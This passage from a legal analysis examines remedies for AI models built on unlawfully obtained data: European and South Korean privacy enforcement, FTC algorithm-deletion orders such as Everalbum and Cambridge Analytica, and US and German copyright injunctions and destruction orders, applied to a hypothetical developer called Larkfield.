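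When this kind of data cannot be erased from the weights, the law would allow an output filter instead. Storage that might now be unlawful would become lawful with safeguards. Larkfield's photographs would count as sensitive biometric data if it used them to identify people, but the exception would not cover them because Larkfield collected them on purpose.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a US company, collects photographs of faces from the internet, converts each face into a string of numbers, and lets police forces search the results. European authorities have treated both its collection and its searches as unlawful. The table lists the main fines.

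| Authority | Announced | Fine | Payment for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | None announced with the fine |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | More than £7.5 million | None announced with the fine |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None announced with the fine |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million, imposed in 2023 |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million, threatened |

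An authority can penalize a company for each day a violation continues. The French authority gave Clearview two months to stop collecting and using data about people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had. After that, the company would owe €100,000 for each day of delay. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, and in 2023 the authority demanded €5.2 million.

These orders required Clearview to delete photographs and face codes and to stop collecting and searching them, but did not require it to destroy its face recognition algorithm. Clearview keeps the codes in a database outside the algorithm's weights, so it can delete a person's entry without retraining the algorithm. In 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority had ordered Clearview to delete the numerical code for one complainant's face. That order is compatible with the authority's later thesis about language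 models, because each code belonged to one person and Clearview could look it up. But the order does show that turning a face into numbers is not enough to make it anonymous.

Clearview has no office in Europe, and the fines have had little visible effect. In 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. In Britain the dispute is still about whether the law applies. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the UK authority had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal in October 2026. The company argues, among other things, that UK law does not cover processing it does as part of its services to foreign states.

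### Italy and OpenAI

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the first major European action against a generative AI service. Its emergency order restricted the processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of data for training, and age checks. The order applied to the use of the model, and OpenAI did not have to delete or retrain it.

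In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the regulator found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told users enough about it. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* adds that the company also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The fine punished the earlier processing and the campaign informed the public, but neither changed the dataset or the weights.

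A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without settling any of these questions. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main EU establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. It opened an Irish establishment in 2024. Rijo reports in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* that the court reasoned the Garante had lost jurisdiction by the time it imposed the fine.

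The Garante had tried to avoid this problem by separating finished violations from continuing ones. When it announced the fine, it said it had sent the file to the Irish authority, which could investigate any violations that had not ended before OpenAI's Irish establishment opened. The fine was annulled anyway. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum thought the amount questionable but the findings difficult to contest on the merits. The annulment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's training was lawful and whether running the resulting models processes personal data.

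### South Korea's order against Alipay

South Korea's regulator ordered a company to destroy a model. The case involved Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, and Alipay, which processed its transactions with Apple. Apple wanted a score for each customer that estimated whether they had enough money to pay for App Store purchases. Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay data about all its users three times so that Alipay could build a model to calculate the scores. The data included account balances, recent payments, and scrambled phone numbers and email addresses.

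From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay also sent data every day so that Alipay could run and update the model. This affected about 40 million people, including Android users. Fewer than a fifth of Kakao Pay's users had an Apple device.

On 22 January 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) on Kakao Pay and 2.4 billion won on Apple. It did not fine Alipay, but ordered it to destroy the scoring model because Alipay had built it on unlawfully transferred personal data. PIPC (2025) describes the order as a way to address the root cause of the violations. The order targeted the model itself, much like the US Federal Trade Commission's model-deletion orders.

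The Commission justified the order by how Alipay had made the model, not by finding that customer records survived in it, so it did not have to decide between Hamburg and the EDPB. The order also fitted the facts unusually well, because the model was built entirely on unlawful data and its only purpose was to score the people that data described. It would be harder to judge whether such an order was proportionate for a language model trained on trillions of words, some of them unlawfully obtained. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* treats the case as a step beyond the Commission's 2021 action against Scatter Lab, which had confirmed that Korean privacy law covers AI training data.

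Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions and lost in June 2026. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reports that the Seoul Administrative Court held that users' consent to the use of their data for identification and billing did not cover sending it to Alipay or calculating scores. Kakao Pay was considering an appeal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. The judgment supports the Commission's view that the data transfers were unlawful, but the court was reviewing the sanctions on Kakao Pay and did not rule on whether the Commission could make Alipay destroy the model.

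## How the Federal Trade Commission's model-deletion orders work

The FTC began requiring companies to destroy algorithms in 2019, six years before South Korea's order against Alipay. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least nine later settlements with such a clause. Because the companies agreed to these terms, no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them. The Everalbum case is the closest to Larkfield's, and its published documents cover everything from the first allegation to the company's compliance report.

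### What Everalbum did

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app that about 12 million people had installed. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and it turned on face recognition for all mobile app users. In May 2018 it began letting users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union choose whether to use face recognition, and in April 2019 it gave everyone else the same choice.

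The FTC's *Complaint* charges Everalbum with two counts of deception. From July 2018, a help page implied that Everalbum used face recognition only if the user turned it on, which was untrue for most users until April 2019. The company also told people that deactivating an account would delete their photos, but it kept the photos until at least October 2019.

Neither charge concerned training, but the FTC described the training in its complaint. On four occasions, Everalbum had combined faces from its users' photos with faces from public datasets, and it used the resulting datasets to develop its own face recognition technology.

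| Dataset compiled | Users left out | What became of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | None because of where they lived | Everalbum tested and discarded it |
| April 2018 | US and EU residents | Everalbum tested and discarded it |
| June 2018 | Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Everalbum submitted it to a government accuracy test |
| August 2019 | Everyone who had not turned face recognition on | Everalbum used it in the app and sold it to businesses |

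The two deceptions have little to do with these datasets. Everalbum compiled the first three before it posted the help page, and the fourth included only people who had turned face recognition on. All four left out photos from deactivated accounts. Lack of consent is a better reason for deleting the models. The pop-up asked users whether they wanted Ever to create albums of them and their friends, which is different from asking to use their faces in a product for other businesses.

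### What the order required

Everalbum agreed to settle without admitting the allegations, and the FTC voted 4–0 to make the order final in 2021. Under Part III of the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had to delete:

- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, the numerical codes it had computed from faces, unless the user had expressly consented to them
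- within 90 days, any "Affected Work Product"

The last term covers all models and algorithms that Everalbum had developed "in whole or in part" with images or other biometric information from users of the app. A model therefore meets the definition if Everalbum used just one user's photograph to develop it, whether or not anyone could recover the photograph from the weights. Unlike the clause on face codes, the clause on models has no exception for users who consented, so Everalbum had to destroy even the model it had trained only on people who had turned face recognition on.

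The definition is less clear about later models. A model fine-tuned from an affected one probably falls within it, because the developer started from weights trained on the photographs. A new model trained only on an affected model's outputs might not, because its developer never used the photographs directly.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit, but had to explain why and delete the material within 30 days after that duty ended. This exception would matter if the FTC ordered Larkfield to delete its model while the novelist's suit was pending, because she would need the weights to test whether they contain her book.

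The order lasts at least 20 years and would bind a company that took over Everalbum's business. But it has no clause requiring Everalbum to recover copies of a model from its customers.

### What happened afterwards

Everalbum closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the settlement, and later changed its name to Paravision. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, the company said it had deleted the data and algorithms by the time the order became final.

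In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision said it had sent the FTC all three sworn statements on time. It said it had trained the technology it was then selling on public datasets, images of employees who had agreed in writing, and images from foreign suppliers who were required to obtain consent. It also described this technology as among the highest-ranked in the world, which suggests that losing the old models had not ruined the business.

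The published evidence that the models are gone is the company's own sworn statement. The FTC can demand records and interview staff, and whoever signs the statement faces a serious risk of perjury charges if it is false. But model weights are easy to copy, and an inspection that finds no copy does not prove that none exists.

### From Cambridge Analytica to Avast

The table lists the main cases in which the FTC has required a company to destroy models or algorithms.

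| Case | Alleged wrong | What the company had to destroy besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Promised Facebook users not to collect identifying data, then collected it | Any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from the data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users about face recognition and deletion | Any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' biometric information |
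| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data without proper notice to parents and their consent | Any models or algorithms developed even partly with that data |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent and used it for advertising | Models or algorithms developed with data that neither parents nor schools had authorised |
| Ring (2023) | Let staff watch customers' private videos, and trained algorithms on videos without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
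| Rite Aid (2023–24) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Any models or algorithms derived from data connected with the system |
| Avast (2024) | Sold browsing histories after promising to block online tracking | Products or algorithms that its subsidiary Jumpshot had derived from the histories |

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, paid for an app that collected Facebook data from about 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. The researcher Aleksandr Kogan trained an algorithm on the users' survey answers and "likes" to predict personality from likes alone. He then used it to score the friends' personalities, though they had never taken the survey. The algorithm was the reason for collecting the data, so an order covering only the data would have left the company with most of what it wanted.

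Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the commissioners decided the case on undisputed facts rather than through a settlement. The FTC's *Final Order* gave the company ten days to delete the material and permanently banned it from "receiving any benefit" from the data or anything derived from the data. The Everalbum order has no equivalent ban.

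Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, explained why Cambridge Analytica was liable but made no separate argument for destroying its algorithms. He also noted that Kogan and the company's affiliate SCL Elections had both certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, yet other people or companies still had the data or models based on it.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, was a large company still in business. Its Kurbo app offered weight management to children as young as eight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes the case as the first to require model deletion under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). WW also agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. The FTC (2022) let the company keep children's data if it later obtained their parents' consent. The clause on models,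 quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), has no such exception.

The Edmodo and Ring orders linked deletion more closely to the violation. Edmodo, an online education company, had to destroy only what it had built with unauthorised data. The FTC directly challenged the use of customers' videos to train algorithms in its case against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, so Ring is a better precedent than Everalbum for a case about training itself.

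Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, bought a face recognition system from another company and used it in its shops. The FTC did not accuse it of training a model unlawfully. As Lee points out, the order covered models derived from data Rite Aid had collected, so it may not have covered the model that misidentified customers. The order also required Rite Aid to ask third parties that had received the data to delete it and anything derived from it.

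### OkCupid and Clarifai

In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring Gravy Analytics, a company that sold people's location data, to delete old location records and the products it had built from them. The agency's leadership then changed with the new administration. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the government's AI policy. The Rytr order had not required model deletion, but the decision to set it aside suggests that a 20-year order can end much sooner.

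The facts of the FTC's 2026 case against the dating site OkCupid would have suited a model-deletion order. In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the two companies had no formal agreement and that OkCupid placed no limits on how Clarifai could use the photos. OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy not to share personal data in this way.

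Clarifai deleted its models, but the FTC did not order it to. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. It has no clause on deleting photos or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. On April 16, it told Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. If the statement about the models is wrong, the FTC could not punish Clarifai for breaking the order. Clarifai has not said how long it used the models before deleting them.

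The Next Web calls this the first privacy case under section 5 of the FTC Act since Andrew Ferguson became chair. Given this settlement, Larkfield could not assume that it would lose its model in a case over its users' photographs. But one settlement does not show that the agency has abandoned model deletion, especially since the company with the models was not a defendant.

### The FTC's legal powers

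Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. No statute mentions model deletion, so the FTC relies on its general powers to stop unfair or deceptive practices. It can use its own administrative process or sue in federal court, and the rules on past conduct differ between the two.

Under section 5(b), the FTC can bring an administrative case if it has reason to believe that a company "has been or is using" an unfair or deceptive practice. The words "has been" allow it to bring a case even if the practice has already ended. If it proves the case, it can order the company to cease and desist. The FTC used this process against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum.

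Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that allow the FTC to prohibit more than the exact practice it has found, to prevent similar violations later. A rule against training on users' photos without consent clearly fits this purpose. Destroying an already trained model is harder to justify as prevention. A federal appeals court held in *Heater v. FTC* (1974) that the FTC could not use a cease-and-desist order to make a company refund customers for past violations. A company could argue that model deletion also remedies a past violation. The FTC could reply that using the model is future conduct, and that the company has less reason to take data again if it knows it cannot keep the resulting model.

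Section 13(b) lets the FTC seek a court injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the agency accused a drug company of filing baseless petitions to delay a cheaper competitor. The company had stopped in 2012, and the FTC sued in 2017. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware upheld the dismissal, holding that the FTC could not sue based only on a past violation and a likelihood that the company would do it again. Some older decisions elsewhere had been more favorable to the agency.

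Under this rule, the FTC's power to go to court may depend on whether the violation is continuing. If Larkfield's only violation was copying the photographs in 2021, a court that followed *Shire* would dismiss a section 13(b) suit brought in 2026. If Larkfield still told users that it never analyses their pictures, the FTC could show that it was still deceiving them. The false statement would then be the continuing violation, and Larkfield could end it by correcting its website, without taking the model offline.

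To challenge a model's continued use, the FTC would need to show that the use itself is unfair. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC could probably meet this test if the model revealed people's private photographs, but it would have more difficulty if the photographs had only made the model slightly better at recognising strangers.

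The OkCupid case raised the same problem. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* relied on section 13(b), although OkCupid had handed over the photos twelve years earlier. The companies agreed to the order, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC had met the present-violation requirement.

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover money for past violations, reading it as a power to stop present and future conduct. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 either, although it can seek penalties under more specific rules, such as those for children's data. These limits make model deletion one of the few orders that can cost a first-time offender a lot.

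*AMG* also makes "algorithmic disgorgement" an awkward name for the remedy. If the purpose is to take away past gains, a company can argue that the Court has already held that section 13(b) does not authorize such relief. The FTC could answer that *AMG* concerned money, while an order to stop using a model governs future conduct. That answer is plausible, but the agency would have to explain what future harm the deletion prevents.

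The penalty for disobeying a final administrative order can exceed $50,000 a day, so a company that kept a forbidden model for 100 days could owe more than $5 million. A company that ignores a court's injunction risks being held in contempt. Even if keeping the model was lawful before the deadline, the order makes keeping it afterwards a continuing violation.

### Whether the remedy fits the wrong

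FTC officials have mostly defended model deletion as a way to take away unlawful gains. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the acting chair, comparing model deletion to orders that make companies give up money from deceptive sales. Under earlier settlements, companies deleted data but kept the algorithms they had developed with it.

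Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. Courts limit ordinary disgorgement to gains that came from the wrongdoing, but the FTC's wording has no such limit. It also makes no allowance for whether the company acted knowingly or what the public would lose if the model were deleted. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the remedy was plausibly reasonable in the cases so far. He worries about its use against very large models, and about private claimants who could threaten a company's survival over a small claim by seeking deletion.

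The FTC's defenders can reply that taking away the gain is not enough to deter. Suppose a violation brings a company a gain of *G*, and the chance of being caught is *p*. If the company loses only the gain when caught, its expected profit is:

*G* − *pG* = (1 − *p*)*G*

If a company has a one-in-five chance of being caught, it keeps 80% of the gain on average. To remove the incentive, the loss when it is caught must be at least the gain divided by the probability of being caught (*G*/*p*), which here is five times the gain.

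This supports a penalty larger than the gain, but not an unlimited one. Suppose the photographs added $1 million to the value of Larkfield's model, and replacing the model would cost $50 million. If the chance of detection were one in five, a $5 million loss would be enough. A $50 million loss would match the formula only if the chance were one in fifty. Deletion costs a company more when its model is more expensive to replace, even if the wrong is the same.

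Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts consider the company's culpability, compare the hardships on each side, and ask whether a narrower remedy would work. That seems right for private lawsuits, where a judge can also award damages, but it is less complete for the FTC, which often cannot fine a first-time offender and may have only weak alternatives to deletion. The agency has tried milder terms, as in its 2023 case against Amazon over Alexa voice recordings, which ended with a ban on training algorithms on recordings the company had to delete.

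Lee also objects that deletion often misses the source of the harm. She distinguishes between models built from unlawful data and models that hurt people when used. She compares deletion in the first group to the rule that keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of court, and in the second to a product recall. The FTC accused Rite Aid of using face recognition badly, but imposed the kind of order designed for unlawful data. If the flawed model belonged to the supplier, other shops could keep using it. A separate five-year ban on using face recognition in Rite Aid's shops, rather than deletion, protected its own customers.

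Supply chains are a further problem, because one company may collect the data, another train the model and a third sell a service that runs on it. Deletion can then harm people who did nothing wrong and leave the wrongdoers unaffected. In the OkCupid case, which was settled after Lee wrote, the company that broke its promise had no model to delete, and the FTC did not accuse the company that had one. If a hospital had built a service on Larkfield's model, deletion would interrupt the hospital's work as well as Larkfield's business.

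These effects are a reason to plan a deletion carefully, but they do not always justify keeping the model. A regulator can give customers time to find a replacement, as it would when recalling a product. If having innocent customers were a complete defence, a company could protect an unlawful model by selling access to it quickly. Lee's point is stronger when nobody downstream knew of the problem and the model causes no present harm.

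Lee also points out that, without the unlawful data, a company might have trained a similar model on lawful data. Paravision's later technology suggests that this was possible for Everalbum. In that case, the company may have gained by launching earlier or paying less for data, and deleting the model years later does not undo the sales the company made in the meantime.

### Proceeds of a past wrong

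The orders mostly treat a model as the proceeds of a past wrong. The FTC defines what a company must destroy by its origin, not by what it contains or does. In Everalbum, the definition covered even technology that the company had tested and discarded, which was not affecting any customer. The agency did not allege that each face match was a new violation. The ban on receiving any benefit in Cambridge Analytica comes closer to treating later use as wrongful, but the company could violate it only after the order took effect.

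Under this approach, the FTC does not have to show what the weights contain, a question on which both the novelist's case and the European case depend. It only has to trace the model to the photographs and then either persuade the company to settle or persuade a court that deletion is a proper use of its powers.

It is less helpful in a contested case. The FTC's powers under sections 5(b) and 13(b) mainly address future conduct, while its main argument for deletion concerns past gains. An administrative case against Larkfield would be safer, because the FTC could rely on the 2021 copying even if it has ended, and the FTC Act sets no limitation period for a cease-and-desist order. The FTC would still have to explain why stopping Larkfield from repeating the violation requires destroying the model. Larkfield's user cannot bring such a case, because private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

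## What copyright courts can order to be done with a model

Larkfield's novelist can herself ask a court to order the company to stop using its model or to destroy it. In the United States, she must first defeat the fair use defence, because if the copying was fair use, there is no infringement to remedy. Even if she succeeds, the court may let Larkfield keep the model and order it to pay her instead.

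### Whether training infringes copyright in the United States

A judge deciding fair use weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. The purpose factor favours a "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models. Both ruled for the developer on training, but for different reasons.

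In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on the authors' books was highly transformative and therefore a fair use. He compared the authors' fear of a flood of competing books to a complaint about schools teaching children to write. He held separately that fair use did not excuse the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

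Alsup also assumed for the sake of argument that the trained models kept compressed copies of the books. He still found the training to be fair use, and noted that the authors did not claim any infringing text had reached users. If other judges follow him, the novelist could prove that Larkfield's weights contain her book and still have no claim over the weights.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, although he thought training on books without permission would be unlawful in many cases. His main concern was market dilution, where a model can produce so many competing books that people buy fewer of the originals, even if no output copies anything. He thought it was a poor comparison to liken training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works. The 13 authors who sued lost because they had offered almost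 no evidence of this harm, and the ruling binds only them.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with better and worse answers. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, short summaries that Thomson Reuters's editors add to the opinions in its Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes "for a highly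 similar purpose".

Ross's customers never saw a headnote, so the company argued that training was a different kind of use. The court focused on the finished product's purpose rather than the training, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best" (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Ross could have based its questions on ten million free court opinions, and the court held that saving effort did not justify copying the headnotes.

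Montgomery-Reeves limited the ruling, writing that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", since it only returned passages from existing opinions. A language model's developer can argue that its product produces new text for many purposes and does not replace any particular book. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

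A judge who used the same method on Larkfield would ask what its customers do with the model. The novelist would have a much better case if many of them used it to write novels for sale than if they mostly used it to draft emails. She could also point to the pirated source. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues in a brief against OpenAI that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Under Alsup's approach, though, the piracy makes the download unlawful but not the training. That would leave her with a claim over the June 2021 download, which it may be too late to bring.

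More rulings on generative AI are likely soon. Music publishers have asked a California judge to hold that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training on them and through its outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). The judge seemed open to the fair use defence at one hearing (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) but called the company's arguments "slippery" at a later one (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

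### When a judge will stop an infringer

Section 502 of the US Copyright Act allows a court to grant injunctions on reasonable terms "to prevent or restrain infringement". Courts once granted them almost automatically to owners who won. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court rejected that habit and pointed out that it had never followed such a rule in copyright cases either. To get a permanent injunction, an owner must show that:

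- she has suffered an injury that a court cannot repair
- money would not be enough to compensate her
- an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side
- an injunction would not harm the public interest

Copyright owners' argument against fair use can make the second condition harder to meet. They point to deals in which AI companies pay for training data, because lost licence fees can count as harm to the market. The Copyright Alliance brief describes these licensing markets as robust. But if training data has a market price, Larkfield can argue that paying it would compensate the novelist.

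The third condition would also be difficult for her. In the United States, an owner can choose statutory damages, which are fixed by law and do not require proof of loss. For one novel she could get at most $150,000, and only if Larkfield infringed wilfully. If replacing the model would cost $50 million, she could use the threat of a shutdown to demand far more than her book contributed. In a separate opinion in *eBay*, Justice Kennedy thought damages might be enough when an invention is a small part of a product and the owner wants an injunction mainly for bargaining power. Wilf-Townsend proposes similar considerations for model deletion.

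Judges have declined before to block valuable works that infringed a copyright. Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* was based on a short story, and in the 1980s the owner of the story's renewed copyright sued over the film's re-release. In *Abend v. MCA* (1988), a federal appeals court agreed that the re-release infringed. But it said the owner should receive money instead of an injunction, because much of the film's success came from its director and stars, and an injunction would deprive the public of a classic. Larkfield would likewise argue that much of its model's success came from its engineers and the other books in its training data.

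All this assumes that running the model infringes. If the weights contain none of the novel and the outputs do not copy it, an order against the model would restrain lawful conduct to remedy an old infringement. A trial judge once issued a similar order against Accolade, which had copied Sega's game code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. The judge barred Accolade from selling any game developed that way and ordered a recall. The appeals court lifted the order in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) because it considered the copying fair use, so it did not need to decide whether a judge may ban a product that merely results from unlawful copying. The novelist could cite the trial judge's order, but it is weak support.

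### Whether a US court can order the weights destroyed

Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act is the main US provision on destruction. As part of a final judgment, a court may order the destruction of copies that the defendant made or used in violation of the copyright owner's rights. It may also order the destruction of plates, moulds, masters, film negatives and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". The court can instead dispose of these items in another reasonable way. Congress's report on the 1976 Act mentions selling them or giving them to the copyright owner to avoid needless waste.

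The pirated files are copies under any interpretation, so a court could order Larkfield to delete them. The weights count as a copy only if they contain the novel, which in Lemley and Cooper's view depends on how easily someone can extract it. Even if the weights do contain it, a judge who agreed with Alsup could find that fair use excuses that copy, in which case Larkfield did not make it "in violation" of the copyright owner's rights.

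The wording on articles used to reproduce copies may help the novelist when her text is hard to extract from the model. Suppose the model produces a chapter of her book once in 1,000 tries. A judge might doubt that the weights are a copy but accept that they are a means of producing one, as a film negative is. She would need to prove that at least one infringing copy had been made, perhaps an output that reached a customer.

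Larkfield can reasonably answer that every item Congress listed is a tool for reproducing particular works. A printing plate prints one page, but a photocopier copies whatever someone puts on it, and few judges would order a library to scrap its photocopier because a reader had copied a novel. A language model falls between the two because it holds something specific to a few works but has many other uses. The more of those uses are lawful, the less likely a judge is to use a discretionary power to order the model's destruction.

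A model that memorised nothing fits neither part of section 503(b), because it is not a copy of the novel and cannot be used to reproduce it. The FTC's orders avoid this problem because they depend on how a model was made.

### Germany and the Enforcement Directive

German law gives the novelist a stronger right to an injunction. Under section 97 of the German Copyright Act, a copyright owner can demand that an infringer stop if the infringer is likely to infringe again, which courts normally presume after a first infringement. She would not have to show that money would be inadequate compensation. A company that disobeys the injunction risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

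Section 98 lets the novelist demand that the infringer destroy unlawfully made copies it owns or possesses, and that it recall copies or remove them from sale. She can also demand the destruction of equipment the infringer owns, but only if the equipment "predominantly" served to make the unlawful copies. The US wording has no such condition. A general model is used almost entirely to produce other things, so in Germany she would have to show that the weights themselves are a copy. The Munich court's reasoning in the GEMA cases would help her do that.

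Two limits protect Larkfield. First, a court must refuse to order destruction or recall if that would be disproportionate, taking into account the interests of third parties such as the hospital that built a service on the model. Second, the copyright owner cannot have separable parts of a copy destroyed if those parts are lawful in themselves. If Larkfield could remove the novel and leave the rest of the model intact, it would argue that she may demand only that removal. If the novel cannot be separated, that argument fails and proportionality becomes Larkfield's main defence.

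These rules reflect Article 10 of the EU's 2004 Enforcement Directive, which requires member states to let courts order the recall, removal from commerce or destruction of infringing goods and, where appropriate, of materials and tools "principally used" to make them. Courts must weigh the seriousness of the infringement against the remedy and consider third parties' interests. Like the Trade Secrets Directive, Article 10 refers to "goods", which may not include model weights.

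Section 100 of the German Act lets a company that infringed neither deliberately nor negligently pay an ordinary licence fee instead of facing an injunction or destruction. This applies only if those remedies would harm the company disproportionately and the owner can reasonably be expected to accept money. Once the company pays, the law treats the owner as having permitted the use. Larkfield could hardly qualify, because it downloaded books from a pirate collection, but a hospital that had bought a copy of the model in good faith might.

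An injunction can have much the same effect as a destruction order. If a German court forbids Larkfield to reproduce the novel in its weights, Larkfield can no longer keep weights containing the novel in Germany. It could retrain the model without the novel, try machine unlearning, or move its servers abroad. Moving the servers would end the copying in Germany, but it would not satisfy a ban on offering the service to people there.

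### Alternatives to destruction

The table compares the main orders for Larkfield's model. It assumes that the claim is in time and that no defence excuses the copying.

| Order | If the weights contain the novel | If the model only benefited from copying it |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Possible in both countries, subject to discretion in the US and proportionality in Germany | Covers the pirated files but probably not the model |
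| Ban on certain outputs | Available, and the cheapest for Larkfield to obey | Of little use, since the model cannot recite the book |
| Deadline to retrain | Possible as a delayed injunction | Hard to justify without the kind of order the trial judge made in *Sega* |
| Damages | For the training and for later copies | For the downloading and training only |
| Continuing royalty | Possible if a US judge refuses an injunction | No future infringement to pay for |

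A ban on outputs addresses the copies most likely to cost the novelist sales. Larkfield could comply by filtering outputs, but that would leave the book in the weights. The ban's scope would also be hard to define. A judge can easily forbid long verbatim passages, but a close paraphrase or a translation may infringe too, and software is worse at catching those.

Patent courts have used something like a deadline to retrain. After a jury found that Qualcomm's chips infringed Broadcom's patents, a judge let Qualcomm supply some existing customers until January 2009, subject to a royalty, to give it time to redesign the chips. The appeals court approved this in 2008. A copyright judge could likewise let Larkfield run the old model for, say, nine months while it trains a new one without the novel. BLOOM took less time than that to train, so the deadline seems realistic for a prepared developer.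 The cost of retraining would still be disproportionate if one memorised book were the only problem.

A continuing royalty would let the model stay in service and pay the novelist for future copies. It resembles a compulsory licence, which Congress has created for a few uses, such as recording a cover version of a song, but not for AI training. A judge would have to set a price for one book among thousands. If the rate is too low, developers have little reason to ask permission first. Chhabria thought developers would find a way to pay authors if copyrighted books are as necessary for training as the companies say. A judge who refused an injunction and set a royalty would pressure them to do so.

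Damages depend least on what the weights contain, because the 2021 copying was infringement regardless of what the model retained. They also affect the model least, since Larkfield can keep using it after paying.

### The New York Times's request

In its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, the *Times* asked the court to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works" under section 503(b). It also asked for damages and a permanent injunction. To show that the models contained its journalism, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles almost word for word.

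The newspaper's argument is strongest for the training sets, which contain ordinary copies of its articles. For the models, it can argue that the 100 examples show the weights either are copies or can produce them. It can also argue that damages alone would let OpenAI buy, after the fact, a licence the *Times* had refused to sell on those terms.

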